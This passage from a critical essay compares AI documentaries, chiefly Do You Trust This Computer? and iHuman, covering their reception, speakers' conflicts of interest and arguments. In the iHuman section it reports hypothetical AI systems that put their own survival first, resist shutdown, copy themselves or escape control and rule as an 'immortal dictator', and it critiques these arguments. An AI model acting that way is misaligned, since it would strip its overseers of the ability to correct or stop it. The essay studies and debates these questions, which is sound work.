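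The film also won the audience award at CinemAmbiente, an Italian environmental film festival, in 2018, according to The Film Collaborative, and played at the Napa Valley Film Festival that autumn. The University of Pittsburgh's cyber policy institute showed it in a law school courtroom, and Paine joined several professors on a panel afterwards. Film Platform, which carries ROCO Films' educational catalogue, streamed it for another weekend in October 2023. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to Do You Trust This Computer?* recommends it from age 13, compared with age 10 for *AlphaGo*.

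### The immortal dictator in the news

Musk's warning about an "immortal dictator" dominated the April coverage. Live Science began by asking readers to imagine their least favourite world leader as a network of computers, quoted Musk on dictators and anthills, and gave the rest of the film one sentence. CAND's *'Robo-Hitler' Alarm*, on a Vietnamese news site, took the idea further. The Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes protection against technological disasters, reposted a headline that had Musk predicting "We will all serve under an immortal ROBOT DICTATOR". In the film, Musk says only that this could happen if a small group developed superintelligence.

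Some of these writers probably didn't take the quotation from the film. Musk says "from which we could never escape". Live Science has "could", but Ducharme, GeekWire, Digital Trends and Slashdot all have "can never escape". Four outlets are unlikely to have misheard the same word independently, so they probably copied it from each other or from a common source.

The line sums up Musk's fears well but is a poor summary of the film, in which he speaks only about 6 percent of the words. People who read only the news stories would not have expected the film to include a surgeon who had forgotten how to operate by hand, or Stuart Russell on autonomous weapons.

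A few writers did better. Brown mentioned the film's concern with the data people give to smartphones and social networks. Big Think connected it to Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, then in the news. GeekWire named nine other speakers and suspected that three of them, Eric Horvitz, David Ferrucci and Sebastian Thrun, were less afraid of a machine takeover than Musk was.

AI researchers who disagreed with Musk don't seem to have replied to the film at the time. GeekWire referred its readers to Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for a different view, but he was addressing the general issue rather than the film. The closest thing to a rebuttal came before the premiere, from Jonathan Nolan, the film's most talkative interviewee. Sharing a stage with Musk at the South by Southwest festival in March, Nolan said that some of Musk's fears were overblown.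 He also ruled out getting a brain implant, saying "I'm keeping my brain air-gapped," meaning cut off from any network.

### What Musk had at stake

Musk's payment probably had little effect on what viewers saw, since he was paying to distribute a finished film and nothing suggests that he had a say in the edit. He did know Paine, whose *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) had followed Tesla's race against General Motors and Nissan.

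Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left its board in February 2018, two months before the film's premiere, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. That report covers the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders over its move to a for-profit business. The trial also brought out that in 2017 the founders had considered setting up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and giving Musk a majority stake and almost complete control of it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. They never agreed on a plan.

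Viewers who heard Musk warn about DeepMind in the film could not have known that he had recently discussed controlling one of its rivals. He may have been sincere. Someone who thought Google was about to become dangerous might well want a strong competitor and trust himself to control it. But majority control by one man is hard to reconcile with his advice to "democratise" AI.

Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, is a more direct conflict of interest because it was developing the technology for the merger with AI that he recommends in the film. Nobody on screen names the company, but GeekWire and Digital Trends both pointed out the connection.

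Shivon Zilis, who also argues in the film for a faster link between people and computers, was connected to Neuralink as well. Film School Radio called her "OpenAI director" when introducing its interview with Paine, and reviewers repeated the title. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she had advised OpenAI since 2016 but sat on its board only from 2020 to 2023. The advising was unpaid, and she had offered ten hours a week. Lopatto (2026) reports her testimony that from 2017 she worked for Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". California Insider also reports that she was at Tesla and Neuralink during the founders' disputes of late 2017 and early 2018.

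Paine may have filmed Zilis before she took those jobs. But by the time of the release, two of the people who argued for merging with AI were working for a company that hoped to sell the technology to do it, and the publicity identified Zilis only by her OpenAI title.

Paine told The Pitt News that most of the people he interviewed, including Musk, believed in the technology, had built careers on it and had a "vested interest" in its being beneficial. That was why their worries impressed him. When he asked whether anything concerned them or whether it was all hype, they would say they were a little concerned, and he felt a shiver down his spine.

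People are more believable when they admit something that could hurt their business, so it is sensible to judge a roboticist or a software executive by that test. The test works badly for Musk because his warnings could help his company Neuralink. A brain implant sounds better to viewers who fear being left behind by AI. This doesn't make his warnings false, but his stake in the technology can't count as evidence for them.

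### What the critics thought

Rotten Tomatoes counts nine of the film's 13 reviews as positive, a score of 69 percent. Film School Radio reported a score of 75 percent around the end of August 2018, which would be nine out of 12, so one later negative review could explain the difference. *Lo and Behold* scored 92 percent and *AlphaGo* 100. Telescope Film, which collects reviews, lists six critics' scores for Paine's film, ranging from 58 to 80 out of 100.

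The critics who liked the film mostly praised its pace and sense of alarm. The New York Times called it "a sleek and engaging watch". The Hollywood Reporter thought it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject and preferred Nolan to Musk. Farnor (2018), in *VOD film review*, rated his own fear at five before watching and seven afterwards. Film Threat wrote approvingly that the film "effectively plants the seeds of paranoia", but The Critical Movie Critics' *Movie Review* found the same quality melodramatic and heavy-handed.

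Nearly all the critics complained that the film was shallow. The Los Angeles Times found it "engaging and alarming — if not exactly in-depth", with articulate interviewees who had time only for the basics. It still recommended the film as a lively introduction to what was probably the most important public issue of the time. J.B. Spins (2018) thought it would seem a revelation to newcomers but "stitched-together" to anyone familiar with the subject. The Village Voice, in *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"*, found nothing in it that readers could not get from the Sunday papers. The Verge, which gave the lowest mark of the six, called it imaginative and easy to watch but "more misleading than informative".

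Paine's cut from Go straight to poker misled two reviewers into thinking that a single machine had mastered one game after another. Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* reported that DeepMind's AI was the best Go player and the best poker player on the planet. *Will AI Lead Humanity Toward Innovation or Extermination?*, in the young people's magazine KidSpirit, also credited DeepMind with the poker victory, which was Carnegie Mellon's.

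Flick Filosopher also took Musk's unexplained "We have five years" to mean five years until AI escapes human control. The review called the film "frustratingly scattershot" and said it seemed to conflate AI that surpasses people with companies' abuse of data. The reviewer acknowledged that the two are connected, because AI learns from data and could use it to manipulate people, but said the film never makes the connection clear. The reviewer still found the warnings worthy and admired the passage on how quickly people got used to submarine warfare.

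Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing*, from its Motherboard site, was the harshest review and asked the best questions. It pointed out that Affectiva was developing its emotion-reading software to help advertisers, which the film leaves out. Sean Gourley talks about AI displacing millions of workers, but nobody asks him about Primer, the company he runs, whose first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. He had earlier worked on algorithms to predict insurgent activity in Iraq. Vice complained that the speakers describe the future as if it were out of their control, although they were among the people best placed to change it.

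This is a serious fault in a film that ends by complaining about the lack of regulation, since Paine was interviewing people from the industry and could have asked what rules they would accept. Vice overreached when it concluded that many of the speakers cared most about money. It cited two companies as evidence, and the charge doesn't fit someone like Russell, a university professor who was already publishing on a remedy.

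The Village Voice noted that Musk had championed the film. It wished that Paine had said more about an economic system that puts the preferences of "tech titans like Musk" above ethical considerations, and that he had discussed the lack of diversity in Silicon Valley.

Several critics wanted the film to tell viewers what to do. Movie Nation's *Documentary Review* (2018) enjoyed the film but said it lacked the "action" step that usually ends a persuasive speech, and KidSpirit thought it could leave viewers feeling small and hopeless. Nonfics noted that Paine put the call for a ban on autonomous weapons in the middle, where it passes quickly and seems unlikely to succeed. He ended with Musk and the idea of merging with AI, so the remedy viewers remember is the one in which Musk had a commercial interest.

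Nonfics also predicted that the film would be mostly obsolete within months, but in May 2025 Cybercrime Magazine's *Movie Review* (2025) said that it sounded like a film from 2025. The Nonfics critic's passing remark that he hadn't heard of an AI that could write film reviews is now out of date.

### Paine's answer

Paine described the film to The Pitt News as a "mash-up of sci-fi and technology", made for the cinema, with sound mixed by Chris Jenkins, who had won an Oscar for *Mad Max*. He said elsewhere that he wanted to find out what smart people were actually afraid of.

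Paine wanted to know what frightened people, which explains a lot of what the critics disliked. He asked AI professionals about their fears rather than their customers, and this made them sound more worried than they might have if he had asked how likely a disaster was. He also needed their cooperation. He told The Pitt News that getting interviews was by far the hardest part of the film, because the top people were too busy and did not want to look overcautious while governments were putting millions into their programs. Paine didn't say that this made him gentler with them, but a director known for cornering his guests would have gotten fewer interviews.

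In his director's statement of August 2018, he said he hoped to inspire people to keep technology "working on behalf of the greater good". He thought awareness and outcry were already making a difference. Google employees had helped stop their company from doing future work on Maven, a Pentagon drone-targeting project, and California had passed a data privacy law despite opposition from technology companies. Both are good replies to the complaint that the film leaves viewers helpless, but they happened too late for him to include in it.

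Late in 2018, the film's director replied to critics who wanted solutions that filmmakers don't have all the answers and that he trusted audiences to do their own work. Yet when an interviewer asked him what people could do, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons, regulation of data and of work on human-level AI, more women in the field, public education and the democratisation of AI. He thought trying to ban the weapons would expose them as a menace even if the ban failed. The film includes the weapons ban and democratisation but leaves out his other proposals, which would have taken only a few seconds to mention.

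## iHuman (2019): AI as a question of power and control

Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *Drone* (2014), about the CIA's secret drone war, won Norway's national awards for film and television. In Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a write-up of a podcast she recorded with the company, she said the idea for *iHuman* came while she was making *Drone*, when it terrified her to see autonomous weapons "coming up in the pipeline". While Paine began with a question on his laptop, Schei began with a government that killed people in secret, and in *iHuman* she mostly wanted to know who controls AI and what they use it for.

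### From a balanced pitch to a political thriller

Schei spent about five years with AI developers in the United States, Europe and China, according to Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*. UpNorth Film, the Oslo company she co-founded, made the film with the Danish producers Made in Copenhagen and with Think-Film Impact Production. Think-Film's Danielle Turkov Wilson was also the impact producer, who tries to get a documentary seen by influential people.

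The project text at Good Pitch promised to show the pros and cons of AI, including how it could improve health care and help meet the United Nations' sustainability goals. It also promised that the filmmakers would make "groundbreaking use of AI" themselves. The finished film shows hardly any of the benefits. Several speakers mention curing diseases, and Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist who also appears in Paine's film, suggests that station cameras might spot suicidal passengers, but the film shows no doctors using AI or patients benefiting from it.

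Schei explained why in Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman* (2020), an interview that the site first ran at the premiere. She had met people at Amnesty and Unicef with good plans for AI, but she thought its problems "totally outweighed" its benefits, because most of the industry's money went into "spying, brainwashing and killing". She was echoing a remark near the start of her film, apparently by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that AI development is mostly for "killing, spying, and brainwashing". He seems to count targeted advertising as the brainwashing. Neither gives figures, and the claim depends heavily on including advertising, since Google and Facebook earned most of their money from it.

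By the premiere, the publicity for *iHuman* was describing it as a political thriller. The phrase appears in the Norwegian Film Institute's *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*, and Cinephil sold the film as an account of AI's "creeping expansion" under "an illusion of democracy and freedom of choice". The label makes the film easier to sell, but it also suits the material, which includes a secret contract, leaked emails and an employee who resigns on principle. Cinephil quotes a Deadline journalist calling the film "a political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control", but the synopsis on the British Council's site uses exactly the same words, so the description is less spontaneous than it looks.

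### Builders, critics and the man in between

Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)* contains a full transcript of the film and his own essay. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, so some lines can only be matched to people by their content.

The most prominent builders are Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ilya Sutskever. Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped to invent long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and learns what to keep and what to discard. It suits speech, where the meaning of a word can depend on one spoken several seconds earlier. Schmidhuber says LSTM is in nearly a billion iPhones and more than two billion Android phones.

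Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. As a student in Toronto he had worked on the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, according to U of T Magazine's *Heard It Through the AI*. Both men want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sutskever defines as a computer system that can do any human job better than a human. An AGI by that definition would be close to a superintelligence. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, and Hao Li, who creates realistic computer-generated faces, are also builders.

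Max Tegmark, who also appears in Paine's film, warns that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Piroddi's essay also names Stuart Russell as an interviewee, but nobody in the transcript repeats the explanation he gave Paine about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. The film's argument that people could lose control of AI comes mainly from Sutskever, who was trying to build the kind of AI that worried him.

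The critics of state and corporate power are a larger group. They include Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer who was reporting to the United Nations on extreme poverty; Ben Wizner, a civil liberties lawyer who represents the intelligence whistleblower Edward Snowden; the journalist Kara Swisher; the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci; and Eleonore Pauwels, who studies the governance of new technologies.

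Kosinski, who belongs to neither camp, builds programs that predict intimate facts about people and says his mission is to warn them that this is possible. Cambridge Analytica said it had based its models on his work, and he says he has to live with people blaming him for Trump and Brexit. He also admits that his warnings may "give some people new ideas".

### From Facebook likes to Xinjiang

Schei starts with data and elections. Kosinski repeats his comparison of a day's data to a stack of paper reaching the sun, and adds that each person will produce 62 gigabytes a day by 2025. He is more careful about Cambridge Analytica, which he calls one of hundreds of companies using such methods. Swisher compares social networks to "a slot machine of attention". Another speaker says algorithms "partially" push the polarisation seen around the world. Business Doc Europe attributed this remark to Kosinski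 and left out "partially".

Sutskever then explains what AGI could do by asking viewers to imagine their smartest friend with a thousand equally smart friends, all running a thousand times faster than real time, so that each does three years of thinking every day. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand days is about 2.7 years. Together the friends would do about 2,700 years of thinking a day. But many jobs can't be sped up by faster thinking alone, and a clinical trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years.

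The next speakers discuss jobs. Tegmark says that anyone who thinks humans will always be better at some jobs is "betting against science", because AGI can by definition do every job better. But a definition is no evidence that anyone will build such a machine, which is what a sceptic doubts.

Kosinski's most controversial claim is that a program can tell gay people from straight people by their faces, more accurately than humans can. On screen he points to slight differences in jaw shape. But his photographs came from a dating site, where people choose their pose, grooming and camera angle, so the program may have picked up on those choices.

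Even a fairly accurate program would make many false accusations. If it flagged 90 percent of gay men and 10 percent of straight men, then in a crowd of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would flag 45 gay men and 95 straight men. About two out of three accusations would be wrong. Kosinski is right that this is "terrible news" in countries that punish homosexuality, but the danger extends to anyone the program flags.

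Schei moves from private profiling to the police, whose programs can repeat the bias in old arrest records. One speaker calls this a feedback loop and says that American officers stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but past patrols led to 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the program divides 100 patrols in the same proportion and each patrol makes one arrest, the new figures will again be 60 and 40, and they will never show that crime is equal. If the police send every spare patrol to the neighbourhood with more arrests, the gap will grow. Wizner worries about records that nobody needs yet. He says that networks of cameras with face recognition would create a "surveillance time machine", letting governments look back through the life of someone who becomes a suspect years later.

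The film's best reporting is in the military chapter, which is mainly about the Pentagon's Project Maven. A former defence official says that three teams of seven people could get through only 15 percent of the drone footage, and nobody looked at the rest. A political reporter who had obtained Google's internal emails says the company told its staff that its part in the work was worth at most $9 million, while managers expected up to $250 million. The managers also hoped for a certification that would make Google eligible for contracts worth up to $10 billion. Paine's director's statement had welcomed the staff protests, but Schei explains what they were about.

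She also filmed in China, at a face-recognition company that says it has 300,000 developers on its platform and can track which products shoppers look at. A human rights researcher then describes Xinjiang, where a predictive policing program had produced lists of people for the authorities to send to political re-education camps. The researcher says 13 million Turkic Muslims there live among cameras, checkpoints and body scanners. A former Google employee explains why he resigned over Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was planning for China. He sent his resignation letter to the whole company.

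These passages support Schei's argument better than a forecast could, because the camps and contracts already existed. They also complicate her claim to Business Doc Europe that power over AI belongs to "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men". That may describe Silicon Valley, but not the Chinese government or the company she had filmed.

Schei then turns from China to the race between countries. One speaker says that China wants to catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world in AI by 2030, with at least $150 billion behind the plan. Hao Li then discusses deepfakes, videos in which a program replaces or manipulates a face. He explains that with a source and a target, he can make the target appear to say things they never said. Schei illustrates this with a well-known fake of Barack Obama warning viewers about fakes. Government, military and intelligence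 agencies pay for much of Li's research.

### The creature between the interviews

Between interviews, Schei shows an animated AI by Theodor Groeneboom, whom the Gothenburg film festival calls an Oscar-winning animator. IDFA describes the AI as "polymorphous" (constantly changing shape) and says it develops itself and becomes more and more independent. One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) compared the animation to a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*, and called the film as much horror as documentary.

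The growing creature is a clever way to link interviews about advertising, policing and war, but it is also the most misleading thing in the film. The programs that rank Facebook posts, search drone footage and recognise faces in Xinjiang are separate systems with different owners. The creature makes them look like stages in the life of one being, much as Paine's edit ran together the programs that played Go and poker. It also gives the wrong idea of who is responsible, because nobody seems to control the creature. Tegmark says near the end that AI will amplify the goals of "whoever controls it", and that very few people control it now, and the critics in the film would agree.

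### Schmidhuber's stepping stone

As a boy, Schmidhuber wondered how to maximise his impact. He decided to build something smarter than himself that would keep improving, so that he could retire. Late in the film he explains why this prospect doesn't frighten him. He calls himself "a little stepping stone in the evolution of the Universe" towards greater complexity, and says that humankind isn't the crown of creation. In his view, people are preparing the way for something that will travel where they cannot follow and transform the universe, and he finds beauty in being part of this.

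This view could be an accurate forecast and still be a poor guide to what people should do. Schmidhuber assumes that greater complexity is better, and never says why it should matter more than the lives of the people who would be replaced. A parent threatened by a machine could accept his account of the evolution of the universe and still try to switch the machine off.

Schmidhuber also denies that he bears much responsibility. Einstein's parents made Einstein, he says, but they couldn't predict what he would do, so nobody can hold them responsible for it. The comparison fails because the parents didn't design their son's mind or choose what would motivate him, whereas Schmidhuber does make such choices for his machines. Earlier in the film he shows a robot that he is training to be curious and says, "You have to give AI the freedom to invent its own tasks." He admits that this makes the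 machine hard to predict, yet he gives that unpredictability, which he chose to build in, as the reason he isn't responsible.

Schmidhuber doesn't expect governments to stop him. He says regulation won't work because scientists are too curious to respect it and every military power fears falling behind the others. The second reason is serious, since a country that obeys a ban while its rivals cheat may lose a war. But by the same reasoning, governments could never give up any useful weapon, and most have agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, though some have cheated. Schei gives the last word on regulation to other speakers, who call for international governance and human rights law but don't explain how to overcome the rivalry between military powers.

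### Dictatorships and highways

In the first part of the film, Sutskever lists problems that AI will create, including worse fake news, more extreme cyberattacks and fully automated weapons. Then he says, "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships."

He doesn't explain why, but Schei's other interviews suggest a reason. A dictator needs thousands of police, soldiers and officials, and can fall when enough of them refuse orders. He would need fewer of them if cameras and software did much of the watching and autonomous weapons did much of the shooting. That makes a very stable dictatorship plausible, but "infinitely" is a much stronger claim. A regime that no longer feared its own people could still lose a war, run out of money or split over who should succeed the ruler. The "immortal dictator" Elon Musk describes in Paine's film avoids the succession problem because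 the AI itself might rule.

The highway remark comes near the end of the film, shortly before Schmidhuber's stepping stone remark. Sutskever says it is important to program the first AGIs correctly, because otherwise natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. Business Doc Europe reports him saying they must be right the first time, but that is not in the transcript. He doesn't expect such systems to hate people. Humans love animals, he says, but don't ask their permission "when the time comes to build a highway", and he thinks truly autonomous AGIs will "by default" treat us the same way.

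This resembles Musk's anthill analogy, though Sutskever offers a mechanism. If many systems exist, and some resist being shut down or copy themselves, those will become more common even if nobody wants them to. But companies normally select which programs to copy, and they have good reason to choose obedient ones, as farmers breed docile cattle. The natural selection Sutskever describes requires systems that can already spread without permission, or companies too rushed to notice what they are copying.

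He also says that in an arms race to build AGI first, the competitors will have less time to make sure that it "will care deeply for humans". He imagines "an avalanche of AGI development" and thinks it fairly likely that solar panels and data centres will cover the entire surface of the earth. He wants several countries to build AGI together. "The future is going to be good for the AIs, regardless," he says, adding that it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

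Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another of Paine's interviewees, disagreed with the avalanche forecast when he discussed the film with Schei in April 2021. He said superintelligence would not suddenly appear with a "pop", and that people would learn as they went along and be careful. Both men want caution, but they disagree about how much warning there will be. Schei did not side with either forecast in that conversation. She said that people still had choices to make, and welcomed the European Union's proposed AI rules.

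### Amsterdam, then the pandemic

Variety, as quoted by Cinephil, reported that more than 700 people attended a 10 a.m. Sunday screening of *iHuman* at IDFA, the documentary festival in Amsterdam. ESoDoc's *Tonje Hessen Schei* mentions sold-out cinemas and a festival talk with Snowden. The film then screened in Tallinn, Gothenburg and Tromsø, and according to Cinephil it won best Norwegian documentary at the HUMAN festival in 2020.

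After cinemas closed, CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen documentary festival, showed *iHuman* on its public online platform in March 2020. Much of the rest of the film's festival run also fell in the first year of the pandemic. In Britain the film opened on 10 December for eight weeks at independent cinemas, according to Taylor's *iHuman (2019)* (2020). Into Film's *AI documentary 'iHuman' leads this week's new releases* (2020) recommended it to schools and young people that week.

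FilmDates, a British listings site, gives iHuman a cinema release date of 15 February 2021 and a last showing four days later. This was almost certainly not an ordinary cinema run, because English cinemas were shut that month, and the listing may refer to an online screening. Apple TV also dates the film to 2021. No box-office figure seems to exist, but the takings must have been small, given that Rotten Tomatoes has fewer than 50 audience ratings and FilmDates shows 433 votes.

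The film lasted longer as a tool for teaching and debate. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, hosted an online discussion with Schei, officials and technology executives, including Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic. NDLA, a Norwegian provider of free school materials, has a lesson in which pupils consider whether people control technology or technology controls people. ROCO Films' hour-long cut would suit such a class, although it probably shortens or omits at least one of Schei's investigations. The Thessaloniki documentary festival brought the film back in 2025 for a programme called "AI: An Inevitable Intelligence".

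### What reviewers thought

Rotten Tomatoes gives the film 60 percent from five reviews, which is too few to mean much. The score may also understate the film's reception. All five excerpts on the page are favourable, and the score would be 60 percent if the site had counted the two three-star reviews as negative. In one of those two, Cath Clarke of The Guardian called the range and calibre of the interviews Schei's "real coup".

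As Clarke's praise suggests, the film's main strength is that it alone of the four brings together human rights lawyers, Chinese engineers and the people racing to build AGI. That breadth also explains the usual complaint. Kempler, in *iHuman Review*, found the early part a bit light on production values because it was just talking heads. Camden Ferrell, writing for Disappointment Media in May 2020, thought the film was ambitious in trying to consolidate such a complex topic, but that the results were sometimes mixed.

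Halifax Bloggers called iHuman "very bleak", but Taylor, who gave it four stars in March 2020, found its message positive because AI has forced people to ask what being human means. She thought Sutskever was one of the most persuasive speakers, though she described him as a "psychographic specialist", which seems to fit Kosinski better. Nobody seems to have treated Sutskever's warnings as news. He was one of many speakers, and few people outside the field knew his name.

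A viewer on Rotten Tomatoes complained in 2022 that the film was a "political scare-piece" and that anyone hoping for a documentary about the pursuit of AGI had found the wrong one. The tone is unfair, but Schei wasn't very interested in how AGI would work, and nobody in the film argues at any length that it might never arrive.

### Sutskever's second film

On 2 November 2023 the Guardian published *Ilya*, a short film that Schei had made from her interviews with Sutskever. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, its conversational program, in November 2022, and he was now famous. According to the film's publicity, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the interviews took place between 2016 and 2019, when he was developing "the chat language model". OpenAI was working on language models by then, but ChatGPT came out later.

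The short film mixes these old interviews with news clips from 2023 about ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so viewers could easily think Sutskever is commenting on those events. In *iHuman* he says that dramatically more intelligent systems will arrive "in 10 or 15 years from now", but the short film leaves out the timeframe. It adds a remark that isn't in *iHuman*, that AGI might come soon or might take much longer, but is likely enough to come soon that people should take it seriously. It also omits some of his starkest lines, including his prediction that humans will no longer be economically useful for nearly any task, but keeps his remarks about dictatorships and the highway word for word.

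Fifteen days later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for it. In *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, a Fortune article published the next day, Mollman (2023) called him the man at the centre of the shake-up and asked why he was so worried about superintelligence going rogue. The short film had about 220,000 views around then and more than 650,000 by May 2024.

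The interviews can't support the explanation of the crisis that seemed obvious to viewers who found the film that month, in which a frightened scientist tried to stop a reckless businessman. Sutskever gave the interviews at least four years earlier, spoke with as much excitement as fear, and didn't discuss Altman. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and did not cite a dispute over safety. Within days Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

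Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the following month co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build only a safe superintelligence. In *iHuman* he had based much of his confidence on computers becoming perhaps 100,000 times faster. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the company's strategy, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the field needed new ideas as well as larger computers, because existing models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Founding the company is consistent with what he told Schei about wanting to shape the first AGIs so that they would care about people. But it also added another private company to the race to build AGI, and he had told Schei that a race would leave less time for this work and that several countries should build AGI together.

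## Who was interviewed, and how superintelligence was set against present harms

Five people, all men, speak in two of the four films, while Ilya Sutskever speaks in only one. Elon Musk and Sebastian Thrun are in both Herzog's film and Paine's, and Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Michal Kosinski are in both Paine's and Schei's. None of the five is in *AlphaGo*, where nearly everyone who speaks at length worked for DeepMind or played Go.

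The table sorts the speakers by occupation. It includes all 29 speakers named in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for Paine's film. For *iHuman* it includes Hao Li and 16 people from a published cast list, and for the other two films only the main speakers. (w) marks women, and † marks people who founded, ran, advised or worked for a company building AI at the time of the film or in the few years before.

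| Occupation | *Lo and Behold* | *AlphaGo* | *Do You Trust This Computer?* | *iHuman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders, executives and staff | Musk† | Hassabis†, Silver†, Huang† | Musk†, Zilis (w)†, Gourley†, Phoenix†, el Kaliouby (w)†, Horvitz†, Kurzweil†, Ferrucci†, Wisz, Nix | Sutskever†, Goertzel†, Li†, Benjamin |
| Researchers in computing, robotics and mathematics | Kleinrock, Kahn, Nelson, Thrun†, Biswas, Vande Weghe | – | Russell, Thrun†, Ng†, Kaplan, Bringsjord, Lipson, Ishiguro | Schmidhuber†, Russell, Seres (w) |
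| Other academics | Zittrain, Just | Bostrom, Rees | Tegmark, Kosinski | Tegmark, Kosinski, Tufekci (w), Pauwels (w) |
| Doctors and therapists | Cash (w) | – | Herman, Jacome | – |
| Journalists, writers and filmmakers | – | – | Nolan, Barrat, Markoff, Urban, Grassegger, Smolan | Swisher (w), Fang, Woodman |
| Law, human rights, defence and security | Mitnick, Carpenter | – | Fox (w), Singer | Alston, Wizner, Shetty |
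| People describing what happened to them | Nikki Catsouras's mother (w) and other relatives | Lee Sedol, Fan Hui† | – | – |

At least ten of Paine's 29 speakers had a tie to an AI company, compared with four of Schei's 17. Three of Paine's speakers are women, and together they speak about 550 words, roughly 7 percent of the film and hardly more than Musk alone. Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defence, speaks 44 words, although she probably knew more than anyone else in the film about how the Pentagon decides which weapons to buy. Four of Schei's speakers are women, including Kara Swisher and Zeynep Tufekci, who are among the industry's sharpest critics.

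Many of Paine's speakers also knew one another. Russell and Sean Gourley were both at the Future of Life Institute's dinner, Tegmark had co-founded the institute, Musk had helped to fund it, and Shivon Zilis worked for Musk. They may all be right about the danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently. Speakers who appear in more than one film call for the same caution. Kosinski describes a stack of paper reaching the sun in both Paine's film and Schei's, and people who watch both may assume that two sets of filmmakers checked the calculation.

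Schei had promised backers at Good Pitch a film made "through the voices of the AI industry", but she interviewed more lawyers, journalists and social scientists than people who build AI. This is the main reason *iHuman* feels so different from Paine's film, although the two share three speakers.

### The people missing from the films

The word "bias" occurs once in Paine's dialogue list, when Jonathan Nolan concedes that the old television newsreaders may have had a little. Nobody in the film discusses a program that makes worse mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Paine interviews nobody who lost a job, a loan or a school place because of a program. James Barrat forecasts mass unemployment among professional drivers, but no drivers speak in the film.

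Paine could have interviewed people who worked on present harms. In 2016, Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In February 2018, two months before Paine's premiere, she and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Neither researcher is listed as a speaker in any of the four films.

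Both are in *Coded Bias*, Shalini Kantayya's documentary, which opened at Sundance in January 2020, two months after the premiere of *iHuman*. It starts with Buolamwini discovering that a face-detection program could not find her face until she put on a white mask. The other experts include Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks, Deborah Raji and Tufekci, who is also in *iHuman*. The film also shows people affected by such systems. An award-winning Houston teacher describes how a scoring program rated him a bad teacher. Tenants in Brooklyn fight their landlord's plan to put face recognition at the door, and in London the police stop a 14-year-old schoolboy because a camera matched him to the wrong person.

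Such witnesses can describe their own experience in ways a sceptical viewer could check, which Paine's speakers mostly can't. The teacher, for example, can say what score he got and what it did to him. Kantayya leaves things out too. She includes little about machines that might escape control beyond a remark by Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, that general AI is the Hollywood kind and the real kind is mathematics. But her subject was smaller than Paine's, so she had time to finish an argument about it.

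Schei came closer than the other three directors to covering this ground, with her passages on police programs and Xinjiang. Experts describe both.

### Four ways to combine the two dangers

Herzog puts present harms and thinking machines in separate chapters and doesn't connect them. He treats the case of a baby whose parents were too absorbed in an online game to feed her as a story about obsession, and the war in Musk's hedge fund example as a story about robots. But his footage links the two, because a company that judges a game only by how many hours people play has left things out, including the baby, just as the managers of Musk's imaginary fund did.

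*AlphaGo* presents AI as a source of wonder more than danger. It opens with the fear that a machine will humiliate a great man, Lee Sedol. The machine does, but he ends up grateful and the commentators are amazed. His reaction resolves the film's opening fear, so viewers can leave thinking that the larger question about AI has also been answered well. Kohs has no present harms to weigh against this, because the program in his film only plays Go.

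Paine uses present harms to lead into superintelligence, often cutting to Barrat to turn an ordinary example into a warning. Right after Andrew Ng's cheerful story about the cat neuron, Barrat says that it all seems harmless now, but that the machines to come "won't be warm and fuzzy". After children smile at Affectiva's tablet, he says that people will treat machines like children "and we'll pay the price".

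Most of the present-day examples that lead up to superintelligence in *Do You Trust This Computer?* are programs that do what their owners want. The online shop wants an extra two cents from its customer, and the factory that buys the robot Baxter wants lower costs. If such programs become cleverer, their owners become more powerful, but this is no reason to expect the owners to lose control. The flash crash and the fake news on Facebook are better evidence that they could, since the programs' owners wanted neither, but Paine covers both only after the superintelligence argument that they could have supported.

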